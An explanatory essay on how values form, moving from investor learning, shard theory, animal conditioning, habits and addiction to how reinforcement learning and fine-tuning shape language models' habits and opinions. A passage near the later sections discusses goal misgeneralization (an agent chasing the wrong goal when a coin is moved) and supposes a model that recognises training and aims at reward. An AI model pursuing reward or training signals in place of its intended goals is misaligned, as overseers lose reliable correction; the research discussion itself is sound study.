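Q = (1 − w) × Q(model-free) + w × Q(model-based)

The model-based estimate comes from a forecast of the market. The model-free estimate uses no forecast, only how well a holding paid while the investor had it. The investor combines the two, giving the model-based estimate a share *w* of the weight, and then chooses a holding by softmax.

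The two estimates can conflict. Suppose a woman has 20% of her savings in shares and the market has an excellent year. Her forecast improves, which favours buying more shares. Her other estimate favours staying at 20%, because that holding has just paid off. If someone asks what she expects, she reports the forecast, because the other estimate contains no expectation about the market. As a result, her portfolio changes less than the expectations she reports.

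The model-free estimate also changes slowly, because each year's result mainly affects the estimate for the holding she had that year. If she last had 70% in shares fifteen years ago, her estimate for a 70% holding still depends largely on the returns she got then. Old returns therefore keep influencing her choices after they no longer affect her expectations.

The researchers simulated 300,000 investors under each of 600 combinations of settings. Whenever the model-free estimate had some weight, investors' holdings depended more on returns from the distant past than their expectations did. When the two estimates had equal weight, holdings responded to expectations about as weakly as they did among the Vanguard customers. When investors used only forecasts, returns from before they entered the market affected them in the same way as returns they had experienced, which contradicts Malmendier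 and Nagel's findings.

These simulations show that the explanation could work, but not that investors decide this way. Trading costs and inattention could also keep people from acting on their expectations. Even the simulated investors who used only forecasts responded fairly weakly, because they couldn't put less than 0% or more than 100% of their money in shares. A direct test would need to measure each investor's model-free estimates, which nobody can observe, so Barberis and Jin propose observable stand-ins.

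## From weighted concepts to values

The investor who keeps 20% of her savings in shares because that has paid off before probably values them only as a means of making money. If somebody showed her a safer way to earn as much, she might sell them all. The commenter claims that wanting something for its own sake also comes from accumulated weight.

That claim needs five premises:

1. A good outcome strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it, and a bad one weakens them.
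2. The change attaches to the concepts that were active at the time.
3. Such changes add up over many experiences and carry over to new situations.
4. The resulting influences steer choices even when the person expects no reward.
5. Lasting influences of this kind are values.

### Juice and smiles

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner defended a version of this argument in 2022 under the name shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a researcher, explains that a "shard" is an influence on decisions that reinforcement creates and particular contexts activate. On this theory, human values are shards.

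Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice:

1. Some juice reaches the baby's tongue, and the sugar sets off a reward circuit that has been there since birth.
2. Credit assignment strengthens what led up to this, such as reaching for a pouch in plain view.
3. The next time a pouch is in view, the baby is more likely to reach for it. This brings more juice and strengthens the reaching further.
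4. The baby later learns to turn around or crawl to find a pouch. These actions also lead to juice, so they become part of the same influence.
5. Once the child can plan, the influence favours plans that the child expects to lead to juice.

The reward circuit responds only to something simple like sugar, and doesn't represent pouches or kitchens. The child ends up wanting juice, which isn't the same as wanting the circuit to be active. This would explain why most people who know that heroin is intensely rewarding don't want to try it. They have never taken any, so no reward has strengthened the thought of taking it, and their other values count against taking it.

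In CHAI's example, someone sees a friend smile, which is rewarding, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time this produces an influence in favour of friendship. When several shards are active, Pope and Turner describe them as bidding for and against plans, which is much like adding up the weights of active concepts.

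Shard theory agrees with the commenter that goals are not a separate kind of thing. But it gives the friends' joke a different role, because hearing the joke every week would not create a value unless something about it was rewarding. Telling the joke could create one, because the man who tells it is rewarded with a laugh.

### A light worth working for

In *On the origin of the reward function* (2026), the psychologist Francesco Rigoli asks where people's ends come from. He starts from the idea that planning requires knowing both what leads to what and how desirable each outcome is in itself. Suppose opening the fridge leads to chocolate with a probability of 0.9, and the desirability is 10 for chocolate and 0 for an open fridge. Opening the fridge is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, all because of the chocolate.

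Suppose that years of finding chocolate have given the open fridge a value of 2 in its own right, on top of the chocolate's 9, so that opening it is now worth 11. If its owner gets ill from chocolate and no longer wants any, the 9 disappears and the 2 remains. The fourth premise is about whether values like that 2 exist. People do open fridges when they aren't hungry, but that could just be a habit.

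An experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in 2005, which Rigoli describes, deals with both alternatives:

1. Rats repeatedly saw a visual cue, such as a light, and then got sugar water.
2. The researchers gave them the sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, so that they no longer wanted it.
3. The rats then got a lever that turned on the light but delivered no sugar water.

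The rats pressed the lever, and they seem to have wanted the light itself. They can't have been after sugar water, since they no longer wanted it, and pressing wasn't an old habit, because they had learned about the light without a lever. Psychologists call it conditioned reinforcement when a learned signal can reward an action.

A signal further removed from the original reward may become even more independent of it. In a 1980 experiment on second-order conditioning, Rescorla used a tone that predicted a light, which predicted food. After he made the food unattractive, the animals stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. Nobody has tested whether such animals would work to hear the tone. If they would, a chain of signals could lead an animal to value for its own sake something that began as a means to a reward.

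Signals can also become unpleasant, or gain value from what doesn't happen.

| | The signal means it is coming | The signal means it isn't coming |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Rats press a lever to see the signal | Pigeons prefer an option without the signal |
| Shock | Rats avoid a lever that turns on the signal | Animals prefer an option with the signal |

Rigoli suggests that prediction error could explain all four cases. A signal gains value when it predicts a better outcome than the animal expected, and loses value when it predicts a worse one. However, the evidence about signals that food will be missing comes mainly from one study, and researchers haven't shown that animals want a safety signal for its own sake.

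Rigoli argues that wanting a signal for its own sake, even though it is useful only for what it predicts, is a shortcut. Working out every consequence takes too much computation, as in chess, so it helps to want whatever usually leads to good things, such as money. The shortcut fails when the signal no longer leads to anything desirable, as with the rats that worked for a light predicting a drink they no longer wanted.

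### From lights to "respecting tradition"

Nearly all of this evidence concerns lights and tones. The third premise, however, says that values carry over to new situations, and people mostly manage this through abstract concepts. Rigoli gives the example of someone who has learned, through other people's approval, to like attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents. The person's brain might infer that "respecting tradition" is what these have in common, and the person might then pursue tradition in situations where nobody has rewarded it. Rigoli says that no experiment has tested this.

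The commenter supposes that the weekly service restores the weight of religious concepts. It would then also be one of several examples from which a person forms a general value, and that value might last even if the services stopped.

It is unclear whether acquired values last without further reward. Animals eventually stop working for a signal that no longer comes with anything good. Their fear of a tone can return after extinction, but researchers don't know whether an acquired value can return in the same way. People form most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them. That could mean these values need no further reward, or that families and friends continue to reward them.

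### Habits that need no reward

Habits also influence decisions for years and operate when no reward is apparent, so they seem to satisfy the fifth premise even when they don't reflect a value. For example, people who bite their nails don't usually value having bitten nails.

The standard test for a habit is outcome devaluation. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams, in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward and then received the reward together with lithium chloride. Adams then let them press again but gave no reward, because they would have learned something new about pressing if they had tasted it again. Animals with moderate training pressed less, which suggests that they were pressing to get the reward. Animals with much longer training kept pressing, as we would expect of a habit.

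Parkinson and colleagues also spoiled the reward, but tested whether a signal could motivate an action that had never led to sugar water. A habit ties an action to a situation, while a value can lead to new actions. If a man's church closes after he has attended it every Sunday for forty years, he might drive to the empty building one morning out of habit. If he values worship, he will look for another church or listen to a service on the radio.

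For a long time, researchers mostly modelled habits as the product of past rewards. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, proposed that an action becomes habitual simply because the animal keeps doing it:

H(new) = H(old) + α(a − H(old))

*H* is the strength of the habit, α is a learning rate, and *a* is 1 if the animal took the action and 0 if it didn't. This is the delta rule with the animal's behaviour in place of the reward. With α at 0.1, the strength rises from 0 to 0.65 after ten consecutive presses and to 0.99 after 50, whether or not any press produced a reward.

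The model also has a goal-directed part that does respond to reward and usually starts the behaviour. The World Economic Forum's *Habits come from what we do, not what we want to do* (2019) reports that Miller and colleagues tested the model on simulated rodents that chose between two levers. When the reward moved to the other lever, the simulated animals switched levers if they had trained only a little, but kept pressing the old one if they had trained a lot. The simulation shows that repetition could produce habits, but not that it does so in living animals.

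### Learning that ignores mistakes

Anne Collins looked for this process in people. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) analyzes seven data sets from 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia. In the main task, people saw pictures, such as a cat or a cow, and had to learn which of three keys went with each one. They found out after every press whether it was correct. Each block contained two to six pictures, so people could hold the answers in working memory in some blocks but not in others.

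Each picture had two wrong keys. Someone who learns from mistakes should tend to avoid the wrong key they have pressed more often, so their errors should usually be on the other one. People showed this pattern when there were few pictures. With six pictures, it had disappeared in four of the five datasets that tested that many. In two datasets, late errors in blocks with more pictures tended to repeat the wrong key that the person had pressed more often.

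Models that combined working memory with ordinary reward learning couldn't reproduce this, even when the reward-learning part learned nothing from mistakes. The best model combined a fast, forgetful working memory with a slow process that strengthened the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed, right or wrong. This model also fitted best in a version of the task where the feedback was sometimes misleading.

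The slow process can't find the correct answer by itself, but it can learn it from the choices that working memory guides. Suppose there are only two keys, and working memory leads someone to press the correct one 70% of the time. By the formula for habits, the strengths settle near 0.7 for the correct key and 0.3 for the wrong one. The habit favours the correct key even though the slow process never used the feedback, and an observer could easily mistake this for learning from reward.

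This supports the commenter's claim about repetition better than Thorndike's line-drawing experiment did, but here repetition strengthens a habit. It is also a problem for the first premise, since some of the apparent effect of outcomes may come from having acted.

Collins leaves open the possibility that people sometimes learn from reward in the usual way. A model with all three processes fitted slightly worse but could also reproduce the errors. When researchers test people too long after the learning phase for working memory to help, people's choices look like the result of gradual reward learning. Values last for years, so these delayed tests are probably more relevant to them than performance within a block.

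One task in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* separated repetition from reward. Two shapes were worth five points each but appeared with different alternatives, so someone trying to earn points would choose one 30 times and the other only ten. Choosing a shape more often during training led to a stronger habit later.

Devaluation tests have been much less successful at finding habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to induce them, and *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many actions stay goal-directed even after extensive training. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main alternative, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, also failed to detect habits. When people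 do seem to have a habit, the devaluation may have been too weak. *The evaluation of devaluation* points out that someone who has eaten their fill of a snack might keep working for it to save some for later. That study used money instead, and made one of the outcomes cost the person money.

### Does the weight add up?

The third premise also fits poorly with short-term learning. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* examined a game in which people chose repeatedly among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points. The model that described them best replaced the chosen option's old value with the latest reward instead of building up a value over repeated choices.

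Suppose an option has a value of 20 and now gives a reward of 80. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2 would raise the value to 32, but the replacement rule sets it to 80, erasing the earlier experience. The values of the other three options moved gradually towards the average of recent rewards, so older rewards made people slightly more likely to switch. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people use a richer memory of past rewards than a few running totals can hold.

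People who make quick choices for points have little reason to average over the distant past, so they may treat the things they care about differently. Researchers therefore can't assume that lasting values build up by the same process they measure in an hour-long game.

### Which concept gets the credit

Many concepts are active when something good happens, and a reward circuit that detects only sugar or a smile can't identify which of them was responsible. It might strengthen every concept that became active in the last half minute, including many that were active only by coincidence.

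Coincidences tend to cancel out. Suppose everything active just before a reward gains 1, and anything active without a reward loses 0.1. If a baby reaches for a pouch ten times and gets juice nine times, reaching ends up at 9 − 0.1 = 8.9. If the baby also hums 100 times, and juice happens to follow five times, humming ends up at 5 − 9.5 = −4.5.

Concepts that always occur together are harder to separate. When the man in the bar tells his joke and everyone laughs, "making my friends laugh", "being one of the group" and "looking down on blonde people" are all active. If this is the only joke he ever tells, the laughter gives no reason to strengthen one more than another, and he could come away valuing any of them. If his friends laugh just as much at his jokes about accountants, "making my friends laugh" gains more weight than "looking down on blonde people".

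The second premise is therefore plausible but incomplete, because it leaves out which active concept gets the credit. An explanation can draw on the findings on blocking, on flavour and illness, and on rewarded features in the fruit task. In each case, what a learner already expected or was ready to notice affected what it learned.

### A signal for good and bad thoughts

The researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed that credit goes directly to concepts. In his 2023 essays on valence, he describes valence as a single signal in the brain for how good or bad the current thought is. If it is positive, the thought persists, and if the thought is a plan, the person carries it out. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and moves on to another. A concept acquires its own valence from experience, and a thought's valence is roughly the sum of the valences of the concepts in it.

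For example, a woman considers going for a run in the rain. If "being fit" contributes 3, "fresh air" 2 and "getting soaked" −4, the total is 1 and she goes. If she forgets about the fresh air, the total is −1 and she stays at home, even though her values haven't changed.

This makes it easier to separate belief from desire, which the commenter's single weight combined. The woman's knowledge that rain will soak her is a belief about what rain leads to, while the −4 is how bad she finds it. Similarly, a man could have a negative valence for "blonde" without believing anything in particular about blonde people. Any plan involving a blonde applicant would then seem slightly worse to him, and he might look for reasons afterwards.

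Byrnes's account has much in common with shard theory, but it has no separate shards that compete. There is one signal for one thought at a time, and a person in inner conflict switches between thoughts, such as going for a run and staying on the warm sofa. Byrnes also gives a larger role to inborn circuits, which keep correcting the valence of concepts throughout life. Pope and Turner place more emphasis on how people protect their existing values by avoiding experiences that would change them. The extinction of conditioned reinforcement fits Byrnes's emphasis, and the stability of ethical values in adulthood may fit Pope and Turner's.

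### Values without a history of reward

Some things matter to people before experience has added much weight to them. Rigoli lists food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain, and argues that social contact and curiosity belong with them. In every culture researchers have examined, very young children spontaneously help adults and seek to bond with them, and they explore new things even when it brings no other benefit. Without such drives, no outcome would be good or bad. The argument from accumulated weight therefore depends on them and can explain only acquired values.

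Hunger is an inborn drive, but animals still seem to learn from experience how it affects the value of a particular food. In a 1992 experiment by Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. He then fed some of them until they were full and tested all of them with a lever that no longer delivered food. The full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones. They had only ever eaten this food when hungry, and apparently didn't know that it would be less attractive on a full stomach. When the lever delivered food again, the full rats tried the food and soon stopped pressing.

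Twin studies suggest that differences in values such as religiousness are partly heritable. This is compatible with values being learned, because genes could change how rewarding a person finds approval or company, and so influence which values that person learns from experience.

Imitation is a bigger problem for the first premise. In 1961 Bandura and colleagues had children watch an adult attack a doll. Nobody rewarded the adult or the children, but the children were later more aggressive towards the doll than children who had not seen the attack. Rigoli proposes that people sometimes infer what another person wants and begin to want it themselves. If so, a man could pick up contempt for blonde people from his friends even if they never rewarded him with a laugh.

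The evidence for this is weak. Children may copy adults to bond with them, and so still be seeking a social reward. In a 2004 study by Aarts and colleagues, reading about someone who was trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about money. The reading seems to have activated an existing value.

### Preferences that change within minutes

If a preference is the sum of many experiences, a single fact shouldn't be able to undo it. But a single fact can reverse a deliberate judgement, so defenders of slow accumulation have tended to apply the idea to automatic evaluations, the sense of good or bad that arises before a person thinks about something.

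An earlier study seemed to support them. People learned that choosing one imaginary group led to a shape and then to points, while choosing another led to a different shape and a loss. When the shapes swapped outcomes, people's automatic preference for the first group stayed the same. Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, repeated this with 751 people and got the same result. But they also found that people considered the first group morally better both before and after the swap, which could have kept the preference in place.

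Their next two experiments, with 989 and 832 people, used pinecones and seeds instead of groups. In a game about growing a piglet, one of these made a machine dispense food and the other water. One resource made the piglet grow and the other made it shrink. After 20 rounds, some people learned that the smallest piglet would now win, and others learned that food and water had swapped effects. Either change made the previously better item the worse choice. People then watched ten examples in which neither pinecones nor seeds appeared.

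The table shows how much people still preferred that item. The two automatic measures were how quickly people sorted the item together with good words and how pleasant they found an abstract painting just after glimpsing the item. The deliberate ratings are differences on a 100-point scale.

| Preference for the original item | No change | New goal | Swapped effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, sorting words | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
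| Deliberate, same experiment | 24.6 | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| Automatic, rating paintings | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Deliberate, same experiment | 29.3 | 7.7 | 11.4 |

The new information weakened the automatic preference in one experiment and removed it in the other. It didn't reverse the preference in either, even though the item people had preferred was now the worse choice. Some of the old preference may have remained from the 20 rounds, or people may not have fully taken in the change.

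Complete reversals do occur in older studies that Melnikoff and Kurdi cite. In one, people read a single statement revealing that someone they thought was moral was immoral, and their automatic evaluation turned from positive to negative. This can fit with weight building up through repeated experience if the person has switched from one concept to another. Someone who learns that their wine is Riesling and not Chardonnay can immediately feel about it as they feel about Riesling, because they developed that feeling through earlier experience. Similarly, "immoral" already has a strong negative weight before anyone applies it to a new person.

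This explanation is less convincing for pinecones, which nobody had moved to a new category. Alternatively, people may imagine the consequences of the new rule and learn from the imagined experience as if it were real. Weight could then build up without further direct experience. Melnikoff and Kurdi mention this mechanism but haven't tested it.

These experiments count against the idea that all evaluations change slowly. But pinecones were only a means to a prize, so the experiments don't show that one fact can make a person stop caring about something they want for its own sake.

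### Reflection and discovery

People also change their values by thinking about them. The researcher Richard Ngo described one way in 2023, which he calls value systematization. A person comes to see several of their values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, someone who keeps promises, admits mistakes and hands back extra change may conclude that these are all forms of honesty. They can then use honesty to guide their choices in situations that none of the older values covered.

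This begins like Rigoli's inference to "respecting tradition", but it can end with the person giving up a value they started with. Suppose the same person has always told friends comforting lies, and the friends have been grateful each time. If honesty becomes a principle for this person, they may stop lying, even though the lies have brought more reward than the principle ever has. If decisions depended only on the total of past rewards, the person would keep lying.

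One reply is that the principle takes over the combined weight of all the values it covers. The aversion to incongruity that the commenter proposes could also help, since a person who dislikes contradictions has a motive to give up whichever value fits worst. Shard theory similarly suggests that people look for a rule that satisfies all their values in the situations where those values apply. Those values don't constrain what the rule implies in other situations, which may be why moral principles that sound reasonable can have consequences that hardly anyone accepts. These replies may be right, but they make the structure of a person's concepts at least as important as the amount of reward behind each one.

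In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that people don't fully know their own values and learn about them much as they learn facts. They treat reward as evidence about what a person values, just as sight is evidence about what is in front of them. On this view, someone who takes a job in a physics laboratory and finds the work dull has learned something about their values, whereas on the accumulation view the dull days have changed those values.

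The two views differ most clearly when a person has reason to distrust the reward. If someone learns that a drug in the wine caused their enjoyment of a dinner, they can discount the enjoyment as evidence that they like the company. But a process that simply strengthens active concepts would already have strengthened their concept of the company before they learned about the drug.

Treating values as something to discover also fits the distinction between the content of a belief and the evidence for it. Someone who has tried olives once may dislike them as much as someone who has eaten them for years, but has more reason to try them again. It is harder to say what beliefs about one's own values are about. If what a person values is just how they are disposed to choose and feel, then changing those dispositions changes what they value, and it becomes hard to tell whether they have discovered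 a value or formed one.

### Wanting not to want

In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared an unwilling addict, like the one in the commenter's discussion, with one who is happy to be addicted. Both have the same craving and take the drug, but only the unwilling addict acts against what he wants to want.

Activation can explain a lot about how the unwilling addict behaves. Suppose his craving has a weight of 10 and his wish to be rid of it has a weight of 4. At breakfast, with no drug in sight, the craving is 20% active and counts for 2, so the wish outweighs it and he throws his supply away. When he passes his dealer in the evening, the craving is fully active and outweighs the wish by 10 to 4. He can also act in advance by taking a different route home to avoid the dealer.

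The man may not enjoy what he craves. Rigoli cites the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction, which separates wanting from liking. In advanced addiction, people can want a drug intensely while getting little pleasure from it. A high weight would then reflect how past use changed his motivation, and he might reasonably see it as a bad guide to what is worth having.

The account requires a concept that refers to the man's own mind. He can't want to be free of a craving unless he can think of himself as someone who has it. Byrnes's valence fits this well, because "taking heroin" and "being someone who takes heroin" are different thoughts, and one can be attractive while the other is repulsive. Experience changes the weight of this self-concept as it does any other concept's, perhaps when the man comes home and sees his children's faces.

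It is harder to explain why the addict rejects the craving and not the wish. If both are just weights, each opposes the other, and the craving is stronger. Distinguishing habits from values doesn't help. An addict who loses his dealer will find another, which a habit wouldn't make him do, so the craving counts as one of his values by the definition used here.

A better answer is that a desire can be strongest in a particular situation or across most situations. The craving is strongest in the evening, near the dealer, but the wish may prevail at breakfast, at work and with his children, and it agrees with most of the other things he cares about. Rejecting the craving would then mean that most of his values count against it in most situations. This account seems right for many addicts, and it requires only weights, activation and a concept of oneself.

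It doesn't work for a man whose craving is fully active all day and wins every time. He may still insist that it isn't what he really wants. Although an account based only on weights can treat this as a weak influence on what he says but not on what he does, it gives us no grounds for agreeing with him.

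## How training gives neural networks lasting preferences

Someone who trains a neural network can record every reward and knows the rule by which each one changes the network, so they can calculate their cumulative effect. This isn't possible for an addict's craving, because nobody can list all the rewards behind it.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. During supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. Most developers then train it on judgements of how good different answers are. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for each. Some simpler methods use pairs of existing answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

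### What one reward changes

Suppose a network can respond to a situation in several ways. Each behaviour has a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Policy-gradient methods, a widely used family of reinforcement learning algorithms, adjust the scores to raise the average reward. The average effect of one attempt follows in five steps:

1. The network picks a behaviour. It picks behaviour *i* with probability pᵢ, and that behaviour earns a reward of rᵢ.
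2. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, *b*, from the reward. The baseline might be the average of recent rewards.
3. If the network picked *i*, the score of *i* changes by η(rᵢ − b)(1 − pᵢ), where η is the learning rate. If it picked some other behaviour *k*, the score of *i* changes by −η(rₖ − b)pᵢ. (The factors 1 − pᵢ and −pᵢ are the rates at which the logarithm of the chosen behaviour's probability changes with the score of *i*.)
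4. Weighting each case by its probability gives an average change of η[pᵢ(rᵢ − b) − pᵢ(R − b)], where *R* is the average reward over all the behaviours.
5. The baseline cancels out.

This leaves:

expected change in score = η · pᵢ · (rᵢ − R)

Each score therefore changes by the behaviour's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The table shows an example with an average reward of 0.514 and η = 1.

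| Behaviour | Probability | Reward | Reward above average | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.5 | −0.014 | −0.013 |
| Occasional | 0.09 | 0.6 | +0.086 | +0.008 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 1.0 | +0.486 | +0.005 |

The rare behaviour is by far the best, but its probability rises less than the occasional one's because the network tries it only a ninth as often. With enough training it should still become the most common, since its reward stays above average as long as the network ever does anything else. But the network has to try it first, and a behaviour with a probability of 1% has about a 53% chance of not appearing in 64 attempts.

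These scores are the closest thing in a network to the commenter's weights, but repetition affects them differently. Repeating a behaviour multiplies the effect of its outcome, and that effect can be negative. If every behaviour earns the same reward, the expected change in each score is zero, however often the network repeats one of them. In the example, the common behaviour's score falls by more than either of the other scores rises, even though its reward is only slightly below average.

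### Whether the network wants the reward

In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner argued that reward is only a number that sets the size and direction of each change to a network during training. The network needn't represent that number at all, and after training it does whatever the changes have made likely. He concluded that people are wrong when they assume, as they tend to, that a network trained by reward will try to get reward. Shard theory applies the same reasoning to the baby who ends up wanting juice.

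An experiment from the same year shows how a network's goal can differ from its reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the far right. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards during training, so the rewards didn't favour either goal.

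One objection to Turner's view is that reward maximisation is still a good approximation. Mathematicians have proved that many of these algorithms approach the highest possible average reward under ideal conditions, which include trying every behaviour often enough. The approximation helps to predict what a network will do in situations like those in its training, but not what it will do when the coin is moved, because going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward until then.

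Another objection is that some systems do aim at reward explicitly, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and picks the one with the best predicted result. A language model could also come to aim at reward if it can tell that it is in training. Training would strengthen the model's habit of working out what the trainer will reward whenever doing so leads to better results than its other habits.

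Turner's argument is compatible with this, since he only denies that such a goal follows automatically. He seems to be right about what the algorithm does, but his argument doesn't predict which goal a particular network will end up with.

### Random rewards that seem to work

According to the formula, random rewards should teach a network nothing on average. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba specialised for mathematics. They trained it with different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, of which it solved 49.4% before this training.

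| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, half the time, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with others to the same question, so random rewards would have penalised right answers as often as they favoured them. The gain therefore can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers happening to be right.

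Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a detail of GRPO called clipping. The algorithm stops pushing a word's probability up or down once it has moved more than a set fraction in that direction. If the fraction is 20%, the limits for a word with a probability of 0.9 are 0.72 and 1.08. No probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit can take effect. Random rewards push the word up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of the downward pushes, so a likely word becomes more likely.

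In this model, one likely behaviour was writing a solution as Python code, which it could not run. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and in about 95% after training with random rewards. Before training, it was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28% without. If those rates stayed the same, the extra code alone would raise its accuracy to about 59%, which would account for roughly half of the actual gain. Simply making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points.

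When the researchers switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a dependable improvement. Individual runs still got better or worse by chance.

Here, a common behaviour became more common without any useful feedback, much as the commenter would expect. The effect depended on the model, though. Two OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI improved significantly only with correct rewards. One of them already used code in 98% of its answers, but those answers were right less often than its answers without code, so strengthening the habit wouldn't have helped.

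### Skill or memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered another explanation, that Qwen had already seen the test problems. When they gave it only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

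The researchers then trained the Qwen model on arithmetic problems that a program had just generated. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse. They conclude that random rewards had mainly helped the model recall answers.

Memory probably explains a good part of the gains. In Shao and colleagues' results, random rewards added 10.2 points on a 2024 competition, but the weak and misleading rewards added at most 4.5 points on the 2025 competition, whose questions are newer than the models' training text. However, the Qwen model stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done by recalling answers alone. Writing code may also help less with plain arithmetic than with competition problems, so the arithmetic test could underestimate what that habit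 contributes.

Later work hasn't settled the question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers of the network that seem to switch it towards memorised answers. But its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the paper needs to prove. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied a model's answers are, and warns that a model with less varied answers can settle on a poor solution.

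On either explanation, random rewards strengthened something already in the model. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random rewards as a control. If a new training method improves a model no more than they do, it may not have taught the model anything.

### Amplifying old habits and creating new ones

Researchers usually don't know exactly what data a commercial model was pretrained on. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on known mathematical texts. These included three collections of solved problems with recognisable formats, two in code and one in ordinary language. The researchers then rewarded the models for correct answers to school maths problems.

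The models quickly settled on one format and almost stopped using the others. One model originally wrote 62% of its answers in one code format and 28% in another. Within a single pass through the training problems, it switched to the second, which gave it more accurate answers.

The formula predicts this, because with only two behaviours, the expected change in the first one's score is η · p₁ · p₂ · (r₁ − r₂), so the more successful behaviour should gain however rare it is. But when the researchers doubled the amount of the more common format in pretraining, the model settled on that format instead, even though the two formats started with shares similar to those before and the other was still more accurate. The model ended up worse than in the first case.

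One possible reason is that all of a network's behaviours share the same parameters, so strengthening one answer can affect many others. The format a model settled on also depended on its size. Models with 150 million parameters mostly settled on simple code, while models with a billion preferred ordinary language, even in one case where it had been the least common format at the start.

Training with rewards often makes a model's answers less varied. In Echo Chamber, a model became more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but by the end of training it was slightly less likely to solve it at least once in 64 attempts. This suggests that the model had come to produce more of the solutions it could already find and had lost some rarer ones.

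The best evidence here that training does more than amplify existing abilities comes from the arithmetic experiment. Wu and colleagues use the share of problems a model can solve at least once in 16 attempts as a rough ceiling on its original ability. After training with correct rewards, the model exceeded this ceiling on the new problems. That doesn't prove the solutions were new, because a solution the original model had a 1% chance of producing on each attempt would fail to appear in 16 attempts about 85% of the time.

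For long tasks, the distinction between amplifying an ability and creating one may not matter much. Suppose a calculation has ten steps. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete the whole calculation correctly about 0.6% of the time. If training raises its accuracy at each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time. The training has only strengthened steps the model could already do, but a user would see a practically new ability. Zhao and colleagues also found that rewarding correct answers to easy questions improved performance on harder ones.

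### Where a model gets its opinions

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined models' opinions, which are a better guide to how models acquire values than mathematics, where questions have right answers. The researchers asked models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion at many points during training. Another model judged whether each answer supported the subject, opposed it or stayed neutral.

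Supervised fine-tuning had a large and early effect. Fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a collection of artificial examples, instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive, though developers use both collections mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

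The arithmetic of imitation explains why examples can work so quickly. If qᵢ is the share of examples that show behaviour *i*, then:

expected change in score = η · (qᵢ − pᵢ)

This closely resembles the rule for habits, except that the model learns from someone else's behaviour instead of its own. If every example shows the rare behaviour from the first table, its score rises by 0.99, about 200 times as much as the reward raised it. Developers choose different learning rates for the two kinds of training, so the real ratio could be very different. Examples can teach a model something it almost never does because, unlike rewards, they don't depend on the model doing it first.

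Next, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on judgements of which of two answers was better, using two popular datasets and three methods. They slightly overstate their results when they report that opinions hardly changed. One method raised support on climate change by 0.27 and another by 0.20, both more than Alpaca had added on immigration, though most of the changes were smaller.

The researchers suspected that the two answers in a pair usually expressed similar opinions and differed in style or length. If so, the judgements of which answer was better contained almost no information about opinions. To test this, they created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs with a method called DPO raised the model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were marked as better. When the opposing answers were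 marked as better, the model moved only partway towards them. PPO, which penalises a model for moving far from where it started, barely changed the model's opinions in either direction.

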